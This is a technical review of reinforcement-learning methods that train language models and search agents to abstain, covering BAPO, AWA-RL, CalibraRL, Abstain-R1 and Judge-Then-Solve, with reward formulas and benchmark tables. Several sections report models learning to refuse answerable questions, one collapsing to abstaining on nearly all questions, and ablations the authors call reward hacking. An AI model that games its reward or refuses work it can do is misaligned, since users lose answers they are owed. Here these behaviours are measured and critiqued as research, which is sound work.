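The accuracy reward correctly makes "Physics" more likely. But the confidence reward favours "sure" when the model answers "Music" and "unsure" when it answers "Physics". If the two correct answers were wrong instead, the accuracy reward would make no difference, and "Music" with "sure" would have an advantage of +1, so training would reinforce a confident wrong answer.

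An and Xu intended the accuracy reward to prevent this, but it can help only if at least one response is correct. They also removed questions whose answers were very similar before training. That keeps the most uniform errors out of the training data, but it also means the model can't learn to doubt them.

Agreement still catches many other errors. In a test by Huang and colleagues on GSM8K, a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement among 16 responses than a randomly chosen wrong answer about 85 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 6.8 points. But the share of wrong answers that the model endorsed when checking its own work also rose, from 40 to 42 per cent. Their explanation is that the vote removed the errors the model was least sure of and left the ones it made consistently.

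KARL and TruthRL can discourage a repeated error because they score every answer against the reference. If seven responses give the wrong answer "Music" and one is "I don't know", both methods give the abstention an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are "Music", neither method has any effect.

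## BAPO and AWA-RL: search agents that admit they have no answer

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It writes its reasoning, issues a search query and reads the passages it retrieves, then either searches again or answers. In KARL's experiments the models answered from memory, and in TruthRL's any documents they received came with the question. A search agent has to find its own documents, so whether it can answer depends on its queries and the collection it searches, as well as on what it learned in training.

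Zhang and colleagues give an example in *To Answer or to Abstain*, the paper that introduced the RA-F1 score. The question asks how many miles of highways there are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted the person to whom an edict was addressed. The agent's first search found the emperor's invitation to a Tibetan lama, and the second showed that the lama had arrived in Nanjing. The third found the right Wikipedia passage, but the number was missing from the stored text, which read "there are of highways". After another search the agent answered "not enough information". The reference answer is 140 miles. Better reasoning could not have recovered the missing figure, but the same agent might have answered correctly with an intact copy of Wikipedia.

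The knowledge boundary of a search agent therefore moves when the search tool changes. This agent's model card, Hugging Face's *AWA RL*, lists retrieval quality first among the things the agent's reliability depends on. An agent can also err by relying on a bad passage instead of its own correct knowledge. *Trust Within?*, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, addresses this problem by measuring how stable the model's own knowledge is.

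Liu and colleagues argue that the usual signs of uncertainty are less useful for search agents, because a model can be confident in its reading of a misleading passage. In their test, an untrained agent with 7 billion parameters answered about 41 per cent of questions correctly. Discarding the fifth of its answers with the lowest average token probability reduced this to 36.7 per cent of all questions. Roughly 22 per cent of the discarded answers were therefore correct, compared with 46 per cent of those kept, so token probability gave a weak but still useful indication of which answers were wrong.

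### How training for correctness removes abstention

Researchers usually train search agents using GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. To test how this affects abstention, Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent that another team had trained from it in this way. Both models were told to output "I DON'T KNOW" if they could not solve the question. With training, the abstention rate fell from 18.75 to about 4 per cent, while accuracy rose from 41.25 to 51.25 per cent.

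The test had only 80 questions, so these percentages correspond to small numbers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

A fall from 15 abstentions to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, and other training runs had similar results. When Liu and colleagues later trained a 14-billion-parameter model, its abstention rate dropped from 20 to 5 per cent in the first 60 steps, while they were mostly rewarding correctness alone. After Zhang and colleagues trained agents with a binary reward, the agents abstained on less than 2 per cent of questions.

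It is less clear that the trained model became worse at judging what it can answer. Liu and colleagues point to the gap between precision and accuracy, which shrank from 9.5 points to 2. But precision is accuracy divided by coverage, so the gap has to shrink when a model abstains less, whichever questions it abstains on. With twelve fewer abstentions, the model gave eight more correct answers and four more wrong ones, and its truthfulness score rose slightly.

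### BAPO's reward

Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO), which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, supplements the correctness reward with a reward for abstaining. An abstention earns 0.5 if no response in the group is correct and 0 otherwise. If correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, these rewards would produce the same advantages as KARL's reward.

The correctness reward is not that simple, however. It is an F1 score for the overlap between the characters of the answer and those of the reference, and a response in the wrong format earns −1. Wrong answers can therefore earn something. "Music" has five letters and "Physics" has seven, and they share an s, an i and a c, so "Music" scores

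$$\frac{2 \times 3}{5 + 7} = 0.5.$$

This makes it hard to tell when no answer is correct. BAPO's formula gives the abstention reward only if every response in the group has a correctness reward of 0 or less. A single answer of "Music" would break that condition, and so would an abstention, since "I don't know" shares an i with "Physics". Applied literally, the formula would almost never reward abstaining.

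Abstention did increase during training, so the program must have used a looser test, but Liu and colleagues do not describe one. They may have scored overlapping words instead of characters, as is common for these benchmarks, in which case "Music" would score 0. But an answer with the right surname and the wrong first name would still score above 0 and stop the group from earning the abstention reward. If so, BAPO trains the model to abstain less on questions where its answers are near misses than on questions where they are completely wrong.

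### Exploration first, abstention later

In a preliminary experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues applied the abstention reward from the first training step. The model learned to abstain instead of working on hard questions, and its accuracy improved more slowly than with the correctness reward alone. BAPO therefore divides training into two stages.

During the exploration stage, the abstention reward is off unless fewer than 5 per cent of responses are abstentions. This exception keeps a few abstentions in the samples for later. The plateau stage begins once the validation score has stopped improving for five steps, and the abstention reward is available throughout it. In the 14-billion-parameter run, the abstention rate recovered from 5 per cent to more than 25 per cent during this stage.

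Without the 5 per cent floor, the 3-billion-parameter model never abstained in the final test, because it had stopped producing abstentions by the time the plateau stage began. KARL failed in the same way when its first stage used only binary rewards.

During the plateau stage, if all eight responses are wrong answers, BAPO also samples the question again, up to twice, until it gets a correct answer or an abstention. Liu and colleagues justify this partly as a better estimate of the knowledge boundary, since 24 attempts are less likely than eight to miss a correct answer. But a group that starts with seven wrong answers and one abstention gets no further attempts, and BAPO rewards the abstention based on seven failures. Resampling probably helps mainly by finding abstentions for GRPO to reinforce.

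The last component turns off the abstention reward when the answers are diverse, which for a group of eight means at least four different answers. Liu and colleagues interpret diversity as a sign that the model is still exploring the question. If the model abstains twice and answers "Music" six times, the abstentions earn 0.5, but if its six answers are all different and wrong, the abstentions earn nothing.

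FiSCoRe uses agreement in the opposite way, encouraging the model to be sure of answers it repeats and unsure of those it doesn't. BAPO checks the reference answer, so it can discourage a repeated error that FiSCoRe would reinforce. But BAPO doesn't use the signal from questions with scattered answers, which should be the easiest for a model to recognise as beyond its ability.

### Results on four benchmarks

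Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each agent could search up to three times per question, and each search returned five passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the agents on 200 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and on all 125 from Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions written by hand.

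The table gives accuracy, then precision, for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Prompting" is the untrained model told to abstain when it cannot solve the question. "Supervised" is a model fine-tuned on its own correct responses, and on its own abstentions for questions where none of eight attempts was correct.

| Test set | Prompting | Supervised | GRPO, correctness only | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
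| HotpotQA | 52.5 / 62.1 | 24.5 / 68.0 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 58.0 / 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 21.0 / 30.0 | 11.0 / 36.6 | 29.5 / 29.5 | 29.5 / 38.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.5 / 45.5 | 14.5 / 48.2 | 59.5 / 59.5 | 57.0 / 64.1 |
| Bamboogle | 47.2 / 50.8 | 36.8 / 56.0 | 57.6 / 57.6 | 57.6 / 61.5 |
| Average | 39.1 / 47.1 | 21.7 / 52.2 | 51.7 / 51.7 | 50.5 / 57.8 |

The model trained with the correctness reward answered every question, while BAPO abstained on an average of about 14 per cent. Per 100 questions, BAPO gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer correct one. KARL's second stage had a much worse trade-off, losing about one correct answer for every two errors it removed. BAPO's 2-point loss of accuracy on HotpotQA amounts to four questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

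The supervised model learned from labels that followed the same rule for when to abstain, but it lost more than half of the correct answers that GRPO produced. The difference must therefore come mostly from the training method. The supervised model copied a fixed set of responses, while BAPO could keep improving its searches.

The other two sizes gave similar results. With 3 billion parameters, BAPO had an average accuracy of 44.8 per cent and a precision of 52.9 per cent, compared with 45.1 for both under the correctness reward. With 14 billion, its accuracy was 54.0 and its precision 65.7, compared with 56.6 for both. The largest model therefore had the largest drop in accuracy, but it made roughly 15 fewer errors per 100 questions.

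To check whether BAPO's abstentions were justified, Liu and colleagues measured how often the correctness-only model failed on the questions where BAPO abstained. This share, which they call the "rejection success rate", was 76.7 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Abstaining at random would score about 48 per cent, the correctness-only model's overall failure rate, so BAPO chose harder questions than chance would. The real gap is probably somewhat larger, because Liu and colleagues judged failures by the best of five attempts, while the 48 per cent comes from single answers. The other 23 per cent of BAPO's abstentions were on questions that the correctness-only model could answer.

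One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the drawback. The question is where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The correctness-only agent detected that its first search had not found the film, but after a second search it named Ralph Pappier, who appeared in the results, as the director and answered "Shanghai, China". BAPO's agent searched once, found only films with similar titles and answered "I DON'T KNOW". That is better than inventing a director, but the agent could have searched twice more.

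### Whether BAPO avoids too much abstention

Liu and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of BAPO removed. The table adds the model with only the correctness reward, as well as error rates and truthfulness calculated from the averages they reported.

| Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Reliability | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 45.1 | 54.9 | 0 | 45.1 | −9.8 |
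| Full BAPO | 44.8 | 38.4 | 16.8 | 51.3 | 6.4 |
| Without the diversity switch | 43.3 | 36.3 | 20.4 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| Without the switch or the stages | 37.8 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 10.8 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 30.6 | 16.3 | 53.1 | 44.8 | 14.3 |

They describe the last two results as reward hacking and extreme over-conservatism. By their own reliability score, the full method is the best of the four versions of BAPO and the fixed reward is the worst. Ranking the versions by truthfulness exactly reverses the order.

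The fixed reward is essentially TruthRL's, with the same answering threshold of 0.5. A model that gets 45 per cent of questions right when it always answers should abstain often at that threshold, so an abstention rate of 53 per cent is not a sign that training went wrong. Compared with the fixed reward, full BAPO gave 14.2 more correct answers per 100 questions and 22.1 more wrong ones. It is better only if a wrong answer does less than about two thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good.

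BAPO's stages preserve accuracy, as intended. The case for the diversity switch is weaker, because removing it lowered reliability by only 1.2 points. The experiment without the 5 per cent floor gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. That model never abstained, so its training should have ended up much like training with the correctness reward alone, but its accuracy was 40.7 per cent, compared with 45.1 per cent for that reward.

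### AWA-RL: a separate reward for each question

BAPO decides whether to reward an abstention from the current group of responses. Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, starts from an estimate made before training. A version of the model that doesn't abstain attempts each training question several times, and its success rate $p$ determines how much an abstention on that question will earn:

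$$R_{\text{base}} = 1 - \max(p,\ 0.05)^{\gamma}.$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The exponent $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, is called the "courage" factor. Lowering it reduces the reward for abstaining and so encourages the model to answer. For a question with a success rate of 50 per cent, the reward for abstaining is 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 1 but 0.13 when $\gamma$ is 0.2.

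Zhang and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ of 0.2. They explain the reward by comparing $p^{\gamma}$, as the expected reward for an attempt, with $1-p^{\gamma}$ for abstaining. The two are equal when $p^{0.2} = 0.5$, which gives

$$p = 0.5^5 \approx 0.03.$$

This answering threshold would be so low that abstaining would never be the better choice, because the formula treats every success rate below 0.05 as 0.05. Even on the hardest questions, an attempt would be worth 0.55 and an abstention 0.45.

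But a correct answer earns 1, so an attempt is worth $p$, not $p^{0.2}$. If the model's chance of success hasn't changed since the estimate, answering and abstaining are equally good when

$$p = 1 - p^{0.2},$$

which gives a threshold of about 0.245. (At that value $p^{0.2}$ is 0.755.) The next table gives both thresholds, along with results for models that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on search examples before GRPO. The results are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, in per cent.

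| $\gamma$ | Threshold if an attempt is worth $p^\gamma$ | Threshold if it is worth $p$ | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 73.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 48.4 | 30.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 66.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.245 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 62.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |

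The second set of thresholds fits the results better. At $\gamma = 0.125$, the model still abstained on one question in eight, which would make no sense if the threshold were 0.004.

### The correction for each batch

These thresholds apply before AWA-RL adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how often the model abstains. For each batch of questions, it calculates a target abstention rate, the average of $1-p^{\gamma}$. It then measures how far the actual rate is from the target, as a fraction of the target. The reward for abstaining moves towards 1 if the model abstains too little and towards −1 if it abstains too much.

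The correction can be much larger than the base reward. Suppose the target is 20 per cent and a question has a base reward of 0.13. If the model abstains on only 10 per cent of the batch, the reward rises to 0.56. If it abstains on 40 per cent, the reward falls to −0.15, below the reward for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues smooth the correction over successive batches and change it in steps, so that it does not react to random variation.

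In practice, $\gamma$ therefore works largely by setting a target for how often the model abstains. When $\gamma$ is 1, the target rate is the share of attempts that failed before training, which is how often a model would abstain if it abstained exactly when it would otherwise be wrong. The success rates of individual questions mainly affect which questions it abstains on. In the training runs, the abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 steps, at a different level for each value of $\gamma$.

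Two other parts of the set-up make the thresholds approximate. A second reward, weighted more heavily than the outcome reward, goes to responses that cite all the documents needed for the answer. An agent that abstains because it found little will usually do badly on this, so this reward probably pushes the model towards answering. Zhang and colleagues also removed training questions that the model always or never answered correctly in a trial run. Such questions provide no training signal under a binary reward, but the ones the model never got right are the clearest examples of when to abstain.

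### Fixed rewards and unanswerable questions

Zhang and colleagues compared AWA-RL with simpler methods from two starting points. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself, which they call training from scratch. The other was the same model after fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, GPT-oss-120b.

When the model was trained from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9 per cent of the test questions and got none right. With no reward for abstaining, it reached an accuracy of 49.3 per cent. The model learned to abstain even though it could have earned about ten times as much reward by learning to search. A small reward can have this effect because, in a group with no correct answers, a reward of 0.05 changes the model as much as a reward of 0.5 would. With a reward of 0.2, the model abstained on 92.1 per cent of questions and answered the rest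 wrongly, so it had also lost the ability to answer.

AWA-RL started from the same point and did not collapse. With a $\gamma$ of 0.2, its accuracy was 45.9 per cent and its abstention rate was 24.6 per cent.

Fixed rewards worked much better after fine-tuning. A reward of 0.6 gave an accuracy of 43.8 per cent and an error rate of 14.1 per cent, for a truthfulness of 29.7. AWA-RL with a $\gamma$ of 1 had an accuracy of 45.8 per cent and an error rate of 15.9 per cent, for a truthfulness of 29.9. The truthfulness scores for a fixed reward of 0.4 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 were also within 0.2 points of each other. AWA-RL did better at lower abstention rates. With a $\gamma$ of 0.25, it gave 2.1 more correct answers per 100 questions than a fixed reward of 0.2, and slightly fewer wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues did not try fixed rewards between 0 and 0.2 after fine-tuning, so there is no direct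 comparison near their recommended setting.

The other main control kept the binary reward and mixed unanswerable questions into the training data. The percentages below are for answerable test questions.

| Share of unanswerable questions | From scratch: accuracy | Abstention rate | After fine-tuning: accuracy | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2 | 0.5 | 54.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 6.0 | 54.5 | 0.1 |
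| 20% | 42.5 | 29.3 | 55.1 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 1.8 |

The same training data made one model abstain on more than half of the questions and the other on almost none. Zhang and colleagues describe the second model as overconfident and say it ignored the unanswerable questions, but their results don't establish this. Under a binary reward, abstaining on an answerable question counts as an error, so training rewards the model for abstaining only on unanswerable ones. A model that learned this perfectly would also answer nearly every question in a test made up of answerable ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the model did on unanswerable questions, which would show whether it had ignored them in training.

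They also tried adding refusals to the supervised training data, without GRPO. The resulting models abstained on 11 to 13 per cent of questions whether refusals made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the examples, so this method gave little control over the abstention rate.

### Which answers AWA-RL gives up

The main result compares a $\gamma$ of 0.2 with no reward for abstaining, both after fine-tuning. The reward raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 100 questions, the agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer correct ones. The 2.3-point loss of accuracy is only slightly larger than the 2.1-point difference between two of the paper's runs from scratch with the same binary reward, which scored 47.2 and 49.3 per cent.

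Zhang and colleagues chose a $\gamma$ of 0.2 because it gave the highest RA-F1, which is lenient towards guessing. A $\gamma$ of 1 scores higher on truthfulness, at 29.9 against 25.0. Someone who minds errors as much as they value correct answers would therefore do better with a much more cautious agent than the paper recommends.

The average also hides large differences between the benchmarks.

| Test set | Accuracy, no abstention reward | Accuracy, $\gamma = 0.2$ | Abstention rate, $\gamma = 0.2$ | Error rate, $\gamma = 0.2$ |
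|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.4 | 68.4 | 9.7 | 21.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1 | 50.8 | 34.1 | 15.1 |
| MuSiQue | 39.2 | 39.5 | 13.7 | 46.8 |

All the lost accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. MuSiQue was much harder, but the agent abstained on it less than half as often and got nearly half its questions wrong. If abstention depended only on the chance of being right, MuSiQue should have had the most abstentions.

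The initial fine-tuning is a likely cause. When trained without it, at the same $\gamma$, the agent abstained on 38.7 per cent of MuSiQue questions and 16.3 per cent of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, which is the expected order. The models that learned refusals from GPT-oss-120b through supervised training alone also abstained mostly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The fine-tuned agent may have learned the stronger model's criteria for insufficient evidence. Those could work when a search plainly fails to find a film or a person, but not when it returns plausible passages about the wrong thing.

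### CalibraRL: documents without a search loop

A model can also receive retrieved passages without choosing the searches itself. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, gave every model the same five Wikipedia passages for each question and modified TruthRL's reward in two ways.

The first change penalises a wrong answer more if the model was confident in it, with confidence measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer earns −1 when confidence is near 0 and −1.5 when it is near 1. A correct answer earns 1 at full confidence and less below that.

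The second change makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group and on how many there are. CalibraRL starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, updates this with the group's correct and wrong answers, and calculates the probability $q$ that the true rate is below 0.5. An abstention earns $q - 0.5$. In the group of eight from the DuBridge question, two correct and four wrong answers give a $q$ of 0.77, so an abstention earns 0.27, whereas TruthRL would give it 0. If the only answer in a group is wrong, an abstention earns 0.25. With six wrong answers and none correct, it earns 0.49. The difference between 0.25 and 0.49 has little effect, because neither group contains a correct answer and GRPO rescales the rewards.

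The table gives averages over NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, calculated from the published scores.

| Base model | Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Precision | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | TruthRL | 42.2 | 20.3 | 64.6 | 21.9 |
| Llama3-8B | CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 68.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 38.3 | 22.9 | 60.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CalibraRL | 40.0 | 19.2 | 65.2 | 20.9 |

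With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. With Llama, it only abstained more often, losing one correct answer for each error it avoided. The adaptive reward for abstaining contributed little to either result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with TruthRL's fixed reward of 0 but kept the confidence penalty, truthfulness fell by 0.2 points with Llama and 0.6 with Qwen.

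## Abstain-R1: questions that cannot be answered as asked

The methods described so far train a model to abstain when a question has a correct answer that the model cannot produce. Other questions have no correct answer as asked, because information is missing or a premise is false.

A question can be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) uses an example from competition mathematics. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A question can also be unanswerable because it has a false premise. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example "Which one can we get from an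 apple tree? Banana or orange?"

A sampled success rate can show that a question is too hard for the model, but not that it is unanswerable. A question with no right answer has a success rate of zero however capable the model is, but a question that is merely difficult can also have a rate of zero. If a dataset still lists 7 as the reference answer to the altered blackboard problem, a model that has memorised the original will even appear to know the answer. Researchers therefore have to label unanswerable questions in advance. The right response is also different, because someone who asks the altered problem needs to know what is missing from it.

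### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues built a set of such problems, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), from about 40,000 competition problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter each problem in one of five ways: delete key information, make it ambiguous, add an unrealistic condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question. The model could also leave a problem unchanged. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 87 per cent of the alterations correct, so roughly one in eight of the training problems labelled unanswerable may be mislabelled.

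They trained four models with PPO rather than GRPO, using a binary reward. A response earned 1 only if it correctly answered an ordinary problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary problems alone cut its refusal rate on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, from 30 to 8 per cent. Song and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. They then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table shows the results of both kinds of training in per cent.

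| Test set | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: ordinary | With 10% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: ordinary | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Refused | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
| SUM | Refused | 2 | 90 | 0 | 75 |
| SelfAware | Refused | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| GSM8K | Correct | 90 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| MATH-500 | Correct | 72 | 72 | 43 | 40 |
| AMC 2023 | Correct | 57 | 50 | 15 | 12 |

Accuracy fell more when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. At a share of half, Llama's average accuracy fell from 36 to 25 per cent. The share needed for reliable abstention also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused only 4 per cent of UMWP when 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable, and began to abstain reliably at 30 per cent.

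The reward itself encourages some unnecessary abstention. Let $q$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can tell from reading it, and $p$ the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so abstaining pays when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The threshold is one third for a problem the model would solve half the time and zero for a problem it can never solve, so in the second case any suspicion that something is missing exceeds it.

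SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues take the high refusal rates on these questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only the unanswerable part of SelfAware, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100 per cent.

### Abstain-R1's reward

Zhai and colleagues wanted a model to abstain and identify what information is missing. They began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples. DeepSeek-V3 generated the reasoning and responses, and the questions came from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions.

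The second stage was GRPO on SUM, with about 30 per cent of the questions unanswerable. It ran for 100 steps with five responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001. (The paper lists PPO's method of estimating advantages among its settings, but its text and objective describe GRPO.) Every correctly formatted response earned 1, and the rest of the reward depended on the question.

| Question | Response | Reward |
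|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a correct clarification | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" without one | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

A 3-billion-parameter verifier model checks each clarification against a reference and labels it correct or incorrect. Suppose one of five responses to the altered blackboard problem is "37", two abstain without a correct explanation, and two abstain and point out that the first number is missing. Each response's advantage is then −1.28, −0.54 or +1.18, respectively. Training therefore makes a bare "I don't know" less likely once the model can produce correct explanations. If all five responses abstain, their clarification rewards can still differ.

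The verifier is stricter than OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge for the final tests. In a sample of 174 clarifications on SUM, the verifier accepted 61 and o4-mini accepted 153. Only two passed the verifier but not o4-mini. This strictness makes the reward hard to exploit, but many good clarifications received only 0.3 as a result.

On answerable questions, Abstain-R1's reward ranks abstentions below wrong answers, the reverse of TruthRL's. In the group of eight from the DuBridge question, it would give abstentions an advantage of −1.41, compared with +0.30 under TruthRL. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the wrong answers would get +0.58 and the abstentions −1.73. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to abstain on faulty questions but to guess on sound questions that are too hard for it.

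### The 3B model against larger ones

The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions. Apart from some SUM problems, they come from the same AbstentionBench datasets as the supervised examples. The first two columns of results show percentages for answerable questions, and the last two show percentages for unanswerable ones.

| Model | Correct | Refused | Refused | Refused with correct clarification |
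|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No clarification reward | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| No penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
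| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.9 | 11.5 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 refused more of the unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and gave a correct clarification for more of them. When the models did refuse, though, their clarifications were correct 86 per cent of the time for V3 and 89 per cent for R1, against 81 per cent for Abstain-R1. The comparison also favours Abstain-R1 because the larger models had no training on these datasets and, in the main results, no examples in their prompts. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the untrained 3B model's refusal rate from 9.4 to 59.2 per cent. With five examples, Qwen2.5-32B gave more correct clarifications than Abstain-R1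 and was far more accurate on answerable questions.

The model learned to explain its refusals mostly in the supervised stage. GRPO alone produced almost as many refusals as the full method but few correct clarifications, and removing the clarification reward lowered the score by only about five points.

Zhai and colleagues say the gains do not come from worse performance on answerable questions, since accuracy on these rose from 48.8 to 57.2 per cent. But it reached 67.5 per cent when they trained the same model without unanswerable questions. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer correct answers and about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 answerable questions.

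The penalty for refusing an answerable question limits unnecessary refusals. With this penalty and full credit for the clarification, a model that would solve a problem half the time should abstain only if the problem is at least 60 per cent likely to be unanswerable. Removing the penalty lowers the threshold to one third, the same as in Song and colleagues' reward. This lower threshold fits the rise in unnecessary refusals from 20.4 to 36.2 per cent.

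### Noticing what is missing and answering anyway

AbstentionBench, published in June 2025, found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from.

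Newer models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, and the reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining. They also abstained less accurately than the 83 people who were given similar questions in a small experiment.

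The model often detects the problem with a question but answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A judge model recorded whether the reasoning mentioned missing information and whether the final response abstained. They first tried plain GRPO with the same reward as Abstain-R1, but without the clarification component. The model received 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question. On an answerable question, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

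Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a question can be answered before it tries to solve it. After supervised training on 1,091 examples, the model first checks the question and writes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop and abstain. The GRPO reward adds 1 for following this format and 1 for a response that matches the verdict. A further term, between −0.1 and 0.1, favours shorter failed responses on unanswerable questions and longer ones on answerable questions. Each GRPO group had eight responses.

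Training used mostly mathematical problems with missing premises. The test added four AbstentionBench datasets covering history, mathematics, science and medicine. All three columns are percentages. "Noticed" and "Abstained" are for unanswerable questions, and "Correct" is for answerable ones.

| Model | Method | Noticed | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
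| | Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| | Plain GRPO | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Untrained | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| | Prompt to check for missing information | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| | Plain GRPO | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

The untrained models abstained in only about 40 per cent of the cases where their reasoning mentioned the gap. Judge-Then-Solve raised this to over 99 per cent, but its format makes that almost automatic, because a model that writes "UNANSWERABLE" has to stop. Detection of the gap is more informative. It improved greatly with DeepSeek, but with Qwen it was no better than with the prompt, and Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Plain GRPO was no better than the prompt at getting either model to abstain.

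Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. If 5 in every 100 questions were unanswerable, Judge-Then-Solve with Qwen would give about 2 fewer wrong or invented answers than plain GRPO, but also about 2.6 fewer correct ones.
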